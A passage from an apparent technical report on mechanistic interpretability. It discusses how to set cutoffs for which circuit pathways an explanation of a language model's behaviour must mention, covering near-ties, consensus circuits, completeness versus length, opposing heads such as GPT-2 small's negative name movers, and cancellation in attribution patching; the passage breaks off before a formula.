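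However, the harm of omitting a pathway often depends more on what it does than on its share. In a model that assesses loan applications, a 2% pathway that responds to the applicant's race matters more than a 9% pathway that responds to punctuation. Each pathway then has its own *L* and its own cutoff. The analyst also has to study pathways that the explanation may never mention, to find out what they do before deciding they're safe to omit. A single cutoff works best when the pathways below it are similar in kind or when the analyst has already checked them for anything sensitive.

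A behaviour target is easier to interpret than a raw score. "The circuit reproduces 90% of the logit difference" means much the same in two models, while a divergence threshold of 0.01 may be strict for one and lax for the other. But the analyst still has to justify choosing 90% rather than 80%, and the circuit can grow quickly as the target rises. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit may be highly sensitive to both the measure of performance and the permitted loss.

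An analyst who sets the cutoff by error rate can use the conventional 5%, but must first decide which error to control. Shi and colleagues presume that a connection is necessary, so requiring stronger evidence to reject that presumption keeps more connections and lengthens the explanation. If the analyst instead presumes that every connection is irrelevant, requiring stronger evidence shortens it. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) seems closer to the second approach. It selects connections using a single threshold on their marginal contribution and a statistical threshold that limits the chance of any error across all the tests. It aims, among other things, to exclude "ghost" components that fail under intervention. This is sensible for producing a short and reliable circuit, but a contribution threshold is mainly meant to prevent the opposite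 error, leaving out something that mattered.

The comparison group can also make the threshold too low. The circuit for documenting Python functions passed the test for unnecessary connections, yet Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its connections without affecting faithfulness. In that small model, the random connections had effects of almost zero, so even a tiny effect stood out. A test against zero effect would have a similar problem, because with enough prompts it could detect a share of 0.1%. A statistical test can show that an effect is real, but not that it's large enough to mention.

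Connections whose individual effects are uncertain can still matter as a group. Nikankin and colleagues calculated connection scores on ten resampled versions of the data. On the name task, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small scored positive on some versions and negative on others. They then kept only connections whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a set level. The resulting circuits performed the tasks better in all six combinations of model and task, but matched the full model less well in four. On the name task in a Qwen model, the mismatch rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

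Their conventional 95% interval also depends on another choice, the number of resamples. They divide the spread of scores across the resamples by the square root of that number. But the spread already measures the uncertainty of the average, so dividing it makes the interval about three times too narrow with ten resamples. Adding more resamples of the same data would narrow it further and let more connections pass. The 95% therefore doesn't give the actual chance of error.

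### Near-ties at the cutoff

Another objection is that a cutoff treats nearly equal pathways differently. With a 5% cutoff, an explanation must mention the sixth pathway on the list but may omit the seventh, which contributes 4%. A top-eight rule is worse, because it requires only one of the two pathways that contribute 3% and gives no reason to prefer either.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a case where ties of this kind produced nearly all of an apparent result. They trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One was an ordinary model, and another was trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. To see whether the two used the same heads, Sheng and Fu counted the selected connections through each head and compared each model's top ten.

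The overlap (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) averaged 0.666 for prompts that both models got right, about the same as for two ten-head lists with eight heads in common. But many heads had equal counts, and the program had broken ties by the order of the heads in the model. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028, or an average of about half a shared head per pair of lists. A separate analysis with finer scores, which left no ties at the cutoff, gave an overlap of 0.006, roughly what chance would produce.

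An explanation can handle exact ties by including every tied item or none, but near-ties are harder. An analyst could add a margin of one percentage point below the 5% cutoff to include the 4% pathway, but this would create the same problem for a pathway at 3.9%. A margin makes more sense as an allowance for measurement error. If the analyst can measure shares only to within one percentage point, a pathway measured at 4% may meet the cutoff.

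Any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no has this problem, including exam pass marks and speed limits, and people still find such rules useful. The problem is worst when the reader sees only the final list. If the analyst reports the shares and lists the pathways just below the cutoff, the reader can see that 5% and 4% are close, and it matters little which side of the cutoff each one falls on.

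### Choosing a number to suit the conclusion

An analyst who believes that three pathways matter can choose a 10% cutoff, which leaves exactly three on the list. A colleague who wants to include the 4% pathway can choose a cumulative share of 90%. Neither has misreported a measurement. The objection is that both can choose a cutoff after seeing the results, and it would apply even if both numbers were reasonable.

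The choice of cutoff can affect a study's conclusions as well as its list of what to mention. Sheng and Fu compared models that had different early training before the same final stage, and ranked three kinds of early training by the size of the resulting circuits. Each circuit was the smallest one tested that kept the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, within a set budget. The ranking differed between budgets of 0.04 and 0.08, so an analyst who tried both could report whichever ranking better supported their argument.

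Reporting results at many sizes removes much of this freedom. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of models and tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods, does this by plotting faithfulness against circuit size. As Nikankin and colleagues explain, it then calculates two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. A higher value means that the method is better at finding connections that help with the task.
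- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. A lower value means that the circuits behave more like the full model. This is the measure of mismatch in the results above.

The two scores favor different lists of connections. For CPR, the benchmark ranks connections by their signed scores, so those that work against the answer come last. For CMD, it ranks them by the absolute value of those scores. A circuit without the opposing connections can outperform the full model, which is how CPR can reach 5.6 for Gemma-2 on the name task.

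Scoring across sizes compares methods fairly, because nobody can win by choosing a favourable size. It's less useful for deciding what one explanation must contain. Suppose method A finds better circuits of up to 50 connections and method B finds better circuits above that. They could have the same area under the curve, but a reader who wants a short explanation should prefer A. The analyst also still has to choose a circuit, because the area doesn't identify one, though readers can use the curve to see the results of other choices.

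A simpler safeguard is to fix the cutoff before looking at the results. A shared default, such as the 80% for nodes in attribution graphs, offers similar protection. Even if it isn't the best number, using it prevents an analyst from adjusting the cutoff to suit a conclusion. But the analyst would also have to fix the units, the type of ablation and the total in advance, since changing any of these can move a pathway across a fixed cutoff. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies state the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and a random baseline, among other details. These disclosures allow other researchers to repeat the analysis with different choices, though they don't prevent an analyst from making convenient ones.

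### Agreement across cutoffs

Another way to avoid relying on one cutoff is to try several and keep whatever survives them all. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs. It computes one graph, prunes it at several settings, and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of settings at which the edge survives. The edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit.

Each setting combines a cumulative share for nodes with one for edges. In one run, Parekh obtained these results:

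| Setting (nodes, edges) | Edges kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| 80%, 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90%, 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of all three | 625 | 0.78 |

The consensus circuit is about 40 times smaller than the largest circuit and retains most of the influence. It is identical to the circuit from the strictest setting because the three circuits are nested, so every edge kept at the strictest setting is also kept at the other two.

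The same thing happens with the ten pathways. Cutoffs of 5%, 10% and 20% keep six, three and two of them. All three keep the pathways with shares of 30% and 22%, but only because any pathway that passes the 20% cutoff also passes the lower ones. Adding a 25% cutoff would leave only one pathway that passes them all, and adding more cutoffs below 20% would not change the result. Agreement between the cutoffs therefore shows only that a pathway passes the strictest one, which was already clear from its share.

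Parekh's results follow this pattern. Leaving out the strictest setting raises the consensus from 625 edges to 6,917, while leaving out either of the others has no effect. A slightly different set of three settings gives 887 edges. The overlap between the three circuits averages 0.13, which Parekh treats as a sign of strong disagreement. But for nested circuits, the overlap is the smaller size divided by the larger. In a separate tally of the same run, the 625 edges carry 47% of the influence of all the edges that appear at any setting. The strict consensus omits 6,214 edges that survive at only one or two settings and carry another 45%.

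Parekh recognises that nesting makes the consensus trivial and proposes crossed settings to avoid this. One setting might be strict on nodes and loose on edges, such as 60% and 99%, while another is looser on nodes and stricter on edges, such as 90% and 95%. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. It retained more influence than an equal number of top-ranked edges on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of the 20 Llama prompts.

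This is an improvement, but the consensus may still behave much like a single strict cutoff. An edge has to pass the 60% limit on nodes in the first setting and the 95% limit on edges in the second, which is close to what a single setting with both limits would require. The match isn't exact, because pruning different nodes changes the scores of the remaining edges. The comparison with random edges is also less reassuring than it should be, since in Gemma the consensus beat an equal number of edges drawn at random from the combined circuits on only 37 of 50 prompts.

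The method also needs a cutoff for the stability score. Parekh found that 8,178 edges survived in at least 20% of the 25 settings in a grid, 1,588 in at least half, and 180 in all of them. An analyst who was unsure which pruning threshold to use must now choose a range of thresholds and a required level of agreement.

Parekh used patching to test whether the consensus nodes matter causally. Across 20 prompts, restoring activity at these nodes raised the score of the right answer by an average of 19.4 logits, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes chosen to match the consensus in influence. When Parekh corrupted the model with activity from other prompts instead, the averages were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4, in the same order, and the consensus beat the random nodes on only 12 of 20 prompts. These results are evidence that the selected nodes matter, but it would take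 a direct comparison to show that checking several cutoffs selects better nodes than using one strict cutoff.

Agreement between lists of pathways is more informative when the lists could have differed at the same cutoff. An analyst can produce such lists by redrawing the prompts, changing the type of ablation or repeating the search, and then count how often each pathway passes. Suppose two pathways both have an average share of 6%, but one passes a 5% cutoff in 95 of 100 fresh samples and the other in only 60. The case for including the first in the explanation is much stronger.

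## How much longer an explanation gets as it becomes more complete

An explanation that covers more of the effect on an answer has to mention more pathways, and each extra percentage point usually requires more pathways than the last. In the example with ten pathways, the two largest account for 52% of the effect, the next two bring the total to 76%, and the two smallest add only 5%. If effects add up and the analyst lists the largest first, no pathway adds more than the one before it. Effects inside a real network don't simply add up, so researchers have to measure how completeness grows with length.

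### Connections and features in GPT-2 small

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured it for the name-completion task. The model was GPT-2 small after further training on a billion tokens of web text. A gradient-based method scored all 32,491 connections among the attention heads and MLPs. Elimadi kept the *k* connections with the largest scores, ignoring their sign, and gave every other connection its value from a prompt with the two names swapped. With *Y* as the logit difference, the circuit faithfulness of *k* connections is

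> *F*(*k*) = (*Y*(circuit) − *Y*(corrupted)) / (*Y*(clean) − *Y*(corrupted))

Elimadi tested 16 sizes and recorded the first one to reach each target.

| Circuit faithfulness | Connections | Share of all connections |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% |

Raising faithfulness from 85% to 95% takes 16 times as many connections. The counts are coarse because each size is about twice the one before, so the number needed for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000. Even so, faithfulness clearly rises slowly in the middle of the range, from 87% with 1,000 connections to 91% with 8,000.

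The percentages also overstate how much of the original logit difference a circuit keeps. Swapping the names roughly reverses the logit difference, so a circuit with a logit difference of zero scores about 50%, and one that scores 90% keeps about 80% of the original difference.

The curve varies by behaviour. On the task of completing a range of years, measured by probability, the same model reached 88% with only 128 connections. With more connections the score fluctuated, and at 4,000 it was 87%.

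Elimadi also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that picks out features, and found 1,612 features active at the relevant positions in the name-completion prompts. The top 48 accounted for 50% of the total attribution, the top 193 for 80%, and the top 343 for 90%. The average share is about 1% among the first 48 features, 0.2% among the next 145, and 0.07% among the 150 after that. A 5% cutoff would leave out more than half of the attribution, and a cutoff that kept 90% could be no higher than about 0.07%. The attributions are gradient estimates summed by absolute value, so 90% of the attribution isn't 90% of the behaviour.

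### Why a comparison of two models can change direction

Elimadi mainly wanted to find out whether adversarial training makes a network easier to explain. This training disturbs the input in whatever way most harms the model's predictions, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. The standard and adversarial models started from the same copy of GPT-2 small and were trained on the same text in the same order. For the adversarial model, half of the training loss came from disturbed text. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts.

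| Connections kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The curves for the standard and adversarial models cross somewhere between 512 and 1,000 connections. The standard model's strongest connections account for more of its behaviour than the adversarial model's do, so at a target of 70% it has the smaller circuit, with 512 connections against 1,000. At 80% and 85% the circuits are the same size. At 95% the standard model needs 16,000 connections and the adversarial model needs 2,000, because the rest of the standard model's behaviour is spread over thousands of weak connections.

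The gap at high targets arises partly because the standard model's curve is flat. With 1,000 connections the two models are only four points apart, but the 90% target falls between them. The standard model is three points short and doesn't reach the target until 4,000 connections, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a fourfold difference in length. The result at 95% is more robust, since all four adversarial models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 2,000 connections, and a pair of models trained on different text needed 2,000 and 8,000.

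Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to count as a circuit, which excludes the part of the curve where the standard model is ahead, but the standard model has the larger area under the whole curve (0.87 to 0.60). The adversarial model also used fewer features at every level of attribution (43, 163 and 276), so a shorter list of features didn't guarantee a smaller circuit.

### From 79 heads to 189

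The same problem occurs in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines how a model learns to label sentences from examples in its prompt. A typical prompt has twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence for the model to label. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats.

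The researchers kept 79 heads and replaced the output of all the others with values from similar prompts. They report that about 60% of the margin survived. In one version of the test, 59% survived for labels made of rare words but only 49% for labels such as "foo". They then added 110 heads found while studying labels with ordinary meanings. The resulting 189 heads, 16% of the total, produced a margin 0.89 nats above the intact model's 0.55, or about 1.44.

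This high score doesn't mean the list is complete, because many of the omitted late-layer heads push against the right label, and leaving them out inflates the score. The researchers also replaced outputs only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Every head still worked normally on the earlier text, so explaining the whole process might require more than 189 heads.

To test whether a much shorter list would do, the researchers changed prompts so that the other label became the right one, then traced the change in the margin to the heads that directly produced it. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80%. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the numbers were 8 and 45.

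If no pathway can contribute more than β to an effect of size *M*, an explanation needs at least *M*/β pathways to cover the whole effect, whatever the cutoff. No head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 nats directly, so covering a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads, and three heads could cover at most 46% of it.

A few typical heads also cannot stand in for the rest. About ninety "reader" heads look up the labels of examples that resemble the new sentence. With rare-word labels, removing 17 of a chosen set of 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made matters worse. The removed readers evidently carried information that the other three lacked.

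In a small network, a nearly complete list can still be short enough to read easily. *LAWFUL* studies a transformer that turns recordings of a walking person into radar images, and looks for the components that make it obey the Doppler law, which relates speed to the frequency of the radar echo. Of 18 components, three were enough for targets up to 50%, four for 60%, five for 70%, six for 80% and nine for 90%. The last step again adds the most components, in this case three.

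For language models, whether a short list is enough therefore depends on what the list is for. Ten or twenty attention heads may give a fair idea of where an answer comes from, but reproducing 90% or 95% of the behaviour will probably take hundreds of heads or thousands of connections, unless a better search can find smaller circuits.

### Why the smallest adequate set is hard to find

All these counts come from searches that can miss smaller circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* explains why, using a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines six parts by "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of parts are 1. Removing a part sets it to 0.

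| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ each |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ each |
| *v*₆ | always 0 |

The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the output always equals *x*₂. A circuit is adequate here if it gives the same output for every input. The paper names the three kinds of minimal circuit introduced earlier and adds a weaker one, which comes first here:

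- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of its parts breaks the circuit. The pair *v*₁ and *v*₆ qualifies, although *v*₆ is idle.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single part breaks it. The set *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ qualifies, although *v*₂ and *v*₃ could go together.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any combination of parts breaks it. The pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ qualifies.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no adequate circuit has fewer parts. Here that is *v*₁ alone.

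A search that starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time will discard *v*₆ and then stop, whatever order it uses, because removing any one of the other five parts gives the wrong output on half of the inputs. The search keeps five parts even though one would be enough, and a threshold on single ablations would require an explanation to mention the same five.

The example has five subset-minimal circuits: *v*₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅. Two of those pairs, *v*₂ with *v*₄ and *v*₃ with *v*₅, have no part in common. The smallest circuit may not be unique either. Adding two more copies of *v*₁ would leave the output unchanged and create three circuits of one part each.

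Stronger kinds of minimality take more tests to establish. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with about eight tests, while repeated passes may need about 10,000 tests to guarantee a locally minimal one. Checking every possible set of heads would take more than 10⁴³ tests.

If adding parts to an adequate circuit can never make it inadequate, the search is much easier, because a single pass of removals is certain to end at a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network does not meet this condition, since *v*₁ is adequate alone but not with *v*₂. Neither does the adversarial model in Elimadi's experiment, where the circuit's faithfulness fell from 97% to 92% as it grew from 2,000 connections to 4,000.

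Where the condition holds, it also gives a way to find the smallest adequate circuit. A "blocking set" is a group of parts from which every adequate circuit must include at least one. The smallest adequate circuit is the smallest selection of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set. No known method finds this selection quickly in every case, but existing solvers often do. In tests on small image classifiers, the researchers considered only blocking sets of up to three parts, which gave them a lower bound on circuit size. Some of their circuits were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have been adequate.

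In the same experiments, one kind of completeness added little length. The researchers required some circuits to stay close to the full network on every slightly altered version of an image, not just on the images they tested. These circuits had 2–26% more parts on average, depending on the dataset, than the ordinary circuits, which met the stricter requirement in fewer than half of the cases. The main drawback was computing time, which rose from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

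### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

So far this report has treated longer explanations as more complete, and the burden on the reader as the only objection to length. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the extra detail improves an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute that began with Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The model included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but didn't specify the molecules that make them do so. The philosopher Carl Craver called it a "mechanism sketch" rather than a full explanation because it left out relevant detail. Critics replied that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse. Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches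 to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving things out.

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, goes further and argues that an explanation should include only the factors that make a difference to whether something happens, and leave out those that affect only how it happens. The best explanation is the least detailed causal story that still implies the outcome, or at least makes it very likely. For example, the standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, ignores collisions between molecules. These collisions do happen, but the law would hold approximately without them.

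The two views require explanations of different lengths for the same answer. Suppose "John" starts 3 logits ahead of "Mary", and the ten pathways in the earlier example together add 4 logits in favour of "Mary", so the model answers "Mary" by a margin of 1 logit. The four largest pathways add 3.04 of the 4 logits (76%), which is just enough to overcome the lead of "John", so an explanation in Strevens's style could mention only those four. It wouldn't need their exact sizes, only the fact that together they add more than 3 logits. Explaining why the margin is exactly 1 logit requires all ten pathways.

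In their 2020 reply to the critics, Craver and David Kaplan narrow the disagreement by defending only *relevant* detail, where relevance depends on the contrast the explanation is meant to address. The smallest pathway, with a share of 2%, matters much more to "Why a margin of 1 logit and not 0.9?" than to "Why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" An analyst should therefore state the contrast before setting a cutoff.

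A contribution threshold fits Craver's position better than Strevens's. It drops a pathway that contributes 4% of the effect because the contribution is small, without showing that the pathway makes no difference. To meet Strevens's standard, the analyst would have to show that the network's answer stays the same when all the omitted pathways are removed together. Strevens also points out that leaving something out can imply that it is irrelevant, as when an explanation of Boyle's law omits molecular collisions. Readers of a thresholded list could easily conclude that the missing pathways are irrelevant when they are merely small, unless the analyst reports how much of the effect has been left out.

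### Grouping pathways by function

An analyst can shorten an explanation without dropping pathways by describing many of them together. Wang and colleagues, for example, group 26 heads in GPT-2 small into seven classes. The circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* is much larger, but its main steps fit in a few sentences. About twenty "writers" add to each label information about the kind of sentence that came before it. "Readers" find the labels whose sentences match the new one, and "copiers" in the last layers turn the result into scores. About two dozen "brakes" lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. Other groups detect repeated labels and identify the kind of sentence that needs a label.

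Grouping also accounts for pathways that are individually weak. Removing any single reader lost at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together lost 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing 24 brakes together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

Grouping components shortens an explanation, but it is accurate only if the members of a group do the same thing. When the researchers removed the heads that detect repeated labels, much of one reader head's attention shifted away from the labels, but this did not happen in two others. The statement "the readers respond to repetition" would therefore be true of only some of them. An explanation can state such exceptions, but doing so adds back some of the length that grouping saved.

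Strevens's theory suggests a stricter test. His procedure selects for the best combination of generality, accuracy and cohesion, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth*. Cohesion rules out treating very different processes as one cause just because they have the same result. A thrown rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" isn't a good explanation. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect a repeated name, but in different ways, so by this test an explanation should keep them separate.

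Strevens allows scientists to treat part of a system as a black box and assume that it works. He calls this background a framework, and thinks that explaining how that part works would, in principle, deepen the explanation. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues instead that frameworks improve explanations. If she is right, "several heads detect the repeated name" can be the better answer for someone who wants to know why the model chose "Mary". Someone who wants to stop the model from detecting repeated names needs to know about both routes, since blocking one may leave the other working. The analyst can serve both readers by describing the groups in the main text and listing the individual heads, with their measured effects, in a table.

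### Four reasons for a credit denial

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, the rule that makes lenders give their principal reasons for rejecting a loan application, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This suggested limit on length is for the reader's benefit. When a lender draws reasons from both a credit score and a person's judgement, the suggested maximum is still four in total.

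The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, effective July 21. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, to the provisions on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. None of them affects the number of reasons, and the comment about four reasons is still in place.

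The limit of four reasons is only advice, but lenders are required to include every principal reason, so a lender with five equally important reasons should presumably give all five. The lender couldn't merge them into one vague reason, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If a single factor such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic denial, the lender must name that factor.

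A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does set a maximum. A lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report, so that inquiries don't displace another factor. This list doesn't replace the principal reasons for the denial, so an applicant may receive both.

The commentary doesn't specify how much of a decision the four reasons should cover. The top four of the ten pathways cover 76% of the effect, but in Elimadi's standard model even the top 47 features cover less than half of the attribution. A limit of four may suit a scorecard with a few dominant factors, but in a network like Elimadi's, four individual features would leave most of the answer unexplained.

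## Pathways that oppose or cancel one another

Some pathways work against the network's answer. Suppose three pathways affect the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Two add 6 and 3 logits in favour of "Mary" and the third subtracts 4, so "Mary" leads by 5. An analyst can turn these effects into shares by dividing each by the net total, 5, or by the absolute total, 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, which ignores the signs.

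| Effect | Share of the net total | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 120% | 46% |
| +3 | 60% | 23% |
| −4 | −80% | 31% |

### Net and absolute shares

The two totals lead to different lists of pathways. With the net total, the list also depends on whether the analyst applies the cutoff to the signed share or to its absolute value.

| Cutoff | Signed net share | Size of the net share | Absolute share |
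|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6, +3 | +6, +3, −4 | +6, +3, −4 |
| 25% | +6, +3 | +6, +3, −4 | +6, −4 |
| 50% | +6, +3 | +6, +3, −4 | none |
| 70% | +6 | +6, −4 | none |

The basic rule, *e*ᵢ / *T* ≥ τ, keeps the sign of each contribution, so it can never require an explanation to mention the opposing pathway, whose −80% is below every positive cutoff. An explanation that lists only the two supporting pathways accounts for 9 logits, or 180% of the 5-logit lead. Readers can tell that something is missing only if the explanation includes these figures.

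An explanation can also match the net effect by coincidence. If three pathways have effects of +5, +4 and −4, an explanation that mentions only the first covers exactly 100% of the net effect but omits two pathways that are nearly as large. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an analyst who finds half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones may seem to have recovered the whole behaviour, and they describe this problem as unsolved.

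Both totals have drawbacks. Net shares become very large when support and opposition nearly balance, because the total is then close to zero. Absolute shares always stay between 0 and 100%, but they depend on how finely the analyst divides the network. Suppose the +3 pathway consists of two features with effects of +10 and −7. Counting them separately leaves the net total at 5 but raises the absolute total from 13 to 27. The absolute share of the +6 pathway then falls from 46% to 22%, although that pathway has not changed.

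### Four kinds of cancellation

Effects can also cancel without an opposing component. These cases are harder to detect, because a component can contribute a lot to the network's computation and still have a measured effect of zero.

| Case | Example | Result of single ablation | What reveals the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component opposes the answer | −4 against a total of +9 | The lead grows by 4 | The sign of the effect |
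| Two components offset each other | +5 and −5 | Two large effects | Ablating both together |
| One component's routes offset each other | +4 directly, −4 through a later layer | No change | Path patching |
| A component helps on some prompts and hurts on others | +3 on half, −3 on the other half | No change on average | Effects on each prompt |

A cutoff on the absolute size of single-ablation effects catches opposing components and offsetting pairs. However low it is set, it misses a component whose own routes cancel or whose effects average to zero. A cutoff on signed effects does worst with an offsetting pair. If the two components have effects of +5 and −5, the explanation must mention the first but not the second, so readers aren't told that another component cancels the effect.

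Pathways can offset each other when a later component adjusts an earlier one's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component A that affects the output directly while a component B reads from A and boosts or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish this from a simple chain in which A acts only through B, but path patching can, because the chain has no direct connection from A to the output.

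### The negative name movers

The standard example of opposing components is the pair of negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, when replacing either head's direct contribution sharply raised the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. For each ordinary name mover, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. When they reversed the sign of the negative name movers' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative name movers therefore do nearly the same thing as the name movers, but in the opposite direction.

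Their effects are much larger together than apart. The 26-head circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10 when it runs alone, and removing negative name movers changes it as follows:

| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference | Change | Change as a share of the full model's 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 in layer 11 | 3.13 | +0.03 | 1% |
| Head 7 in layer 10 | 3.27 | +0.17 | 5% |
| Both | 4.07 | +0.97 | 27% |

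The changes from ablating heads 7 and 10 separately add up to 0.20, about a fifth of the change from ablating both together. When one head is missing, the other apparently opposes the answer more strongly. A 5% cutoff on single ablations inside the circuit would narrowly exclude head 7 (4.8% before rounding) and easily exclude head 10, although together they reduce the logit difference by more than a quarter of the full model's value. Without them, the circuit outperforms the full model by 14%.

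Wang and colleagues speculate that training produces heads that lower the score of the right answer because these heads help the model hedge, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the name it ranks higher is right 90% of the time. The average penalty is 0.47 if the model always gives that name a probability of 99%, but 0.33 if it always gives 90%. A head that reduces overconfidence can therefore improve the model's predictions in general, even though it lowers the right answer's score on a task that GPT-2 small almost always gets right.

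Later work supports a broader role for negative heads than handling names. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a detailed study of one such head in GPT-2 small, concludes that head 7 in layer 10 mainly lowers the score of a word that has already appeared in the text and that earlier layers favour as the next word. This effect, called copy suppression, curbs the model's tendency to repeat earlier words.

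Two of Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying gives the right answer, the negative name movers also lowered the score of the correct next token. When the three name movers were removed, the negative name movers opposed the right name less, and head 7 even supported it slightly. A head that suppresses copying has less to suppress when the copying stops. This is one way a network can appear to repair itself after an ablation.

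Calling head 7 "a component that favours John" would therefore be misleading. The head's effect on this task is negative, but its role is to restrain other heads, and an explanation that mentions it should state both.

### Why automated searches miss opposing heads

Conmy and colleagues' search program, ACDC, never found the negative name movers at any threshold τ when it used the logit difference as its measure. With this measure, ACDC discards a connection if removing it lowers the logit difference by less than τ. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards its connections at every positive τ. The resulting circuits can do the task far better than the model they are supposed to explain. Some reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same kind of prompt.

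The Kullback–Leibler divergence counts a change in either direction, but ACDC found the negative name movers only at a very low threshold. At τ = 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all from the published circuit and none negative. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, which involved both negative heads but also several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

Part of the reason may be that a divergence can give an opposing pathway less weight than a supporting one with an equally large effect on the logits. Suppose the model chooses between only two names and the right one leads by 3.56 logits. Removing a pathway that adds 1 logit to this lead gives a divergence of 0.019. Removing one that subtracts 1 logit gives only 0.010, because the right name's probability is already high and has little room to rise. At a threshold of 0.015, the search would keep the supporting pathway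 and discard the opposing one.

### Routes that cancel inside one component

Cancellation can also make attribution patching miss important components. This method saves compute by using gradients to estimate each component's effect instead of ablating it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examined when these misses occur in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One cause is that a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

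Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is +1. If a gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. With a cutoff of 0.5, the component should pass, but its estimate falls below the cutoff.

The correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, GradDrop, interrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

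1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts, and record how much each component's output differs between them.
2. Choose a layer and calculate the gradients with that layer's contribution set to zero, so that no route through the layer counts.
3. Multiply each component's difference from step 1 by its new gradient. This gives an estimate of the component's effect without the blocked layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer.
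5. Add up the sizes of a component's estimates, ignoring their signs, and divide by the number of layers minus one. The "minus one" is there because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.
6. If there are several pairs of prompts, average the results.

In symbols, with *L* layers and Îₗ(*n*) as the estimate for component *n* when layer *l* is blocked, the score for one pair of prompts is

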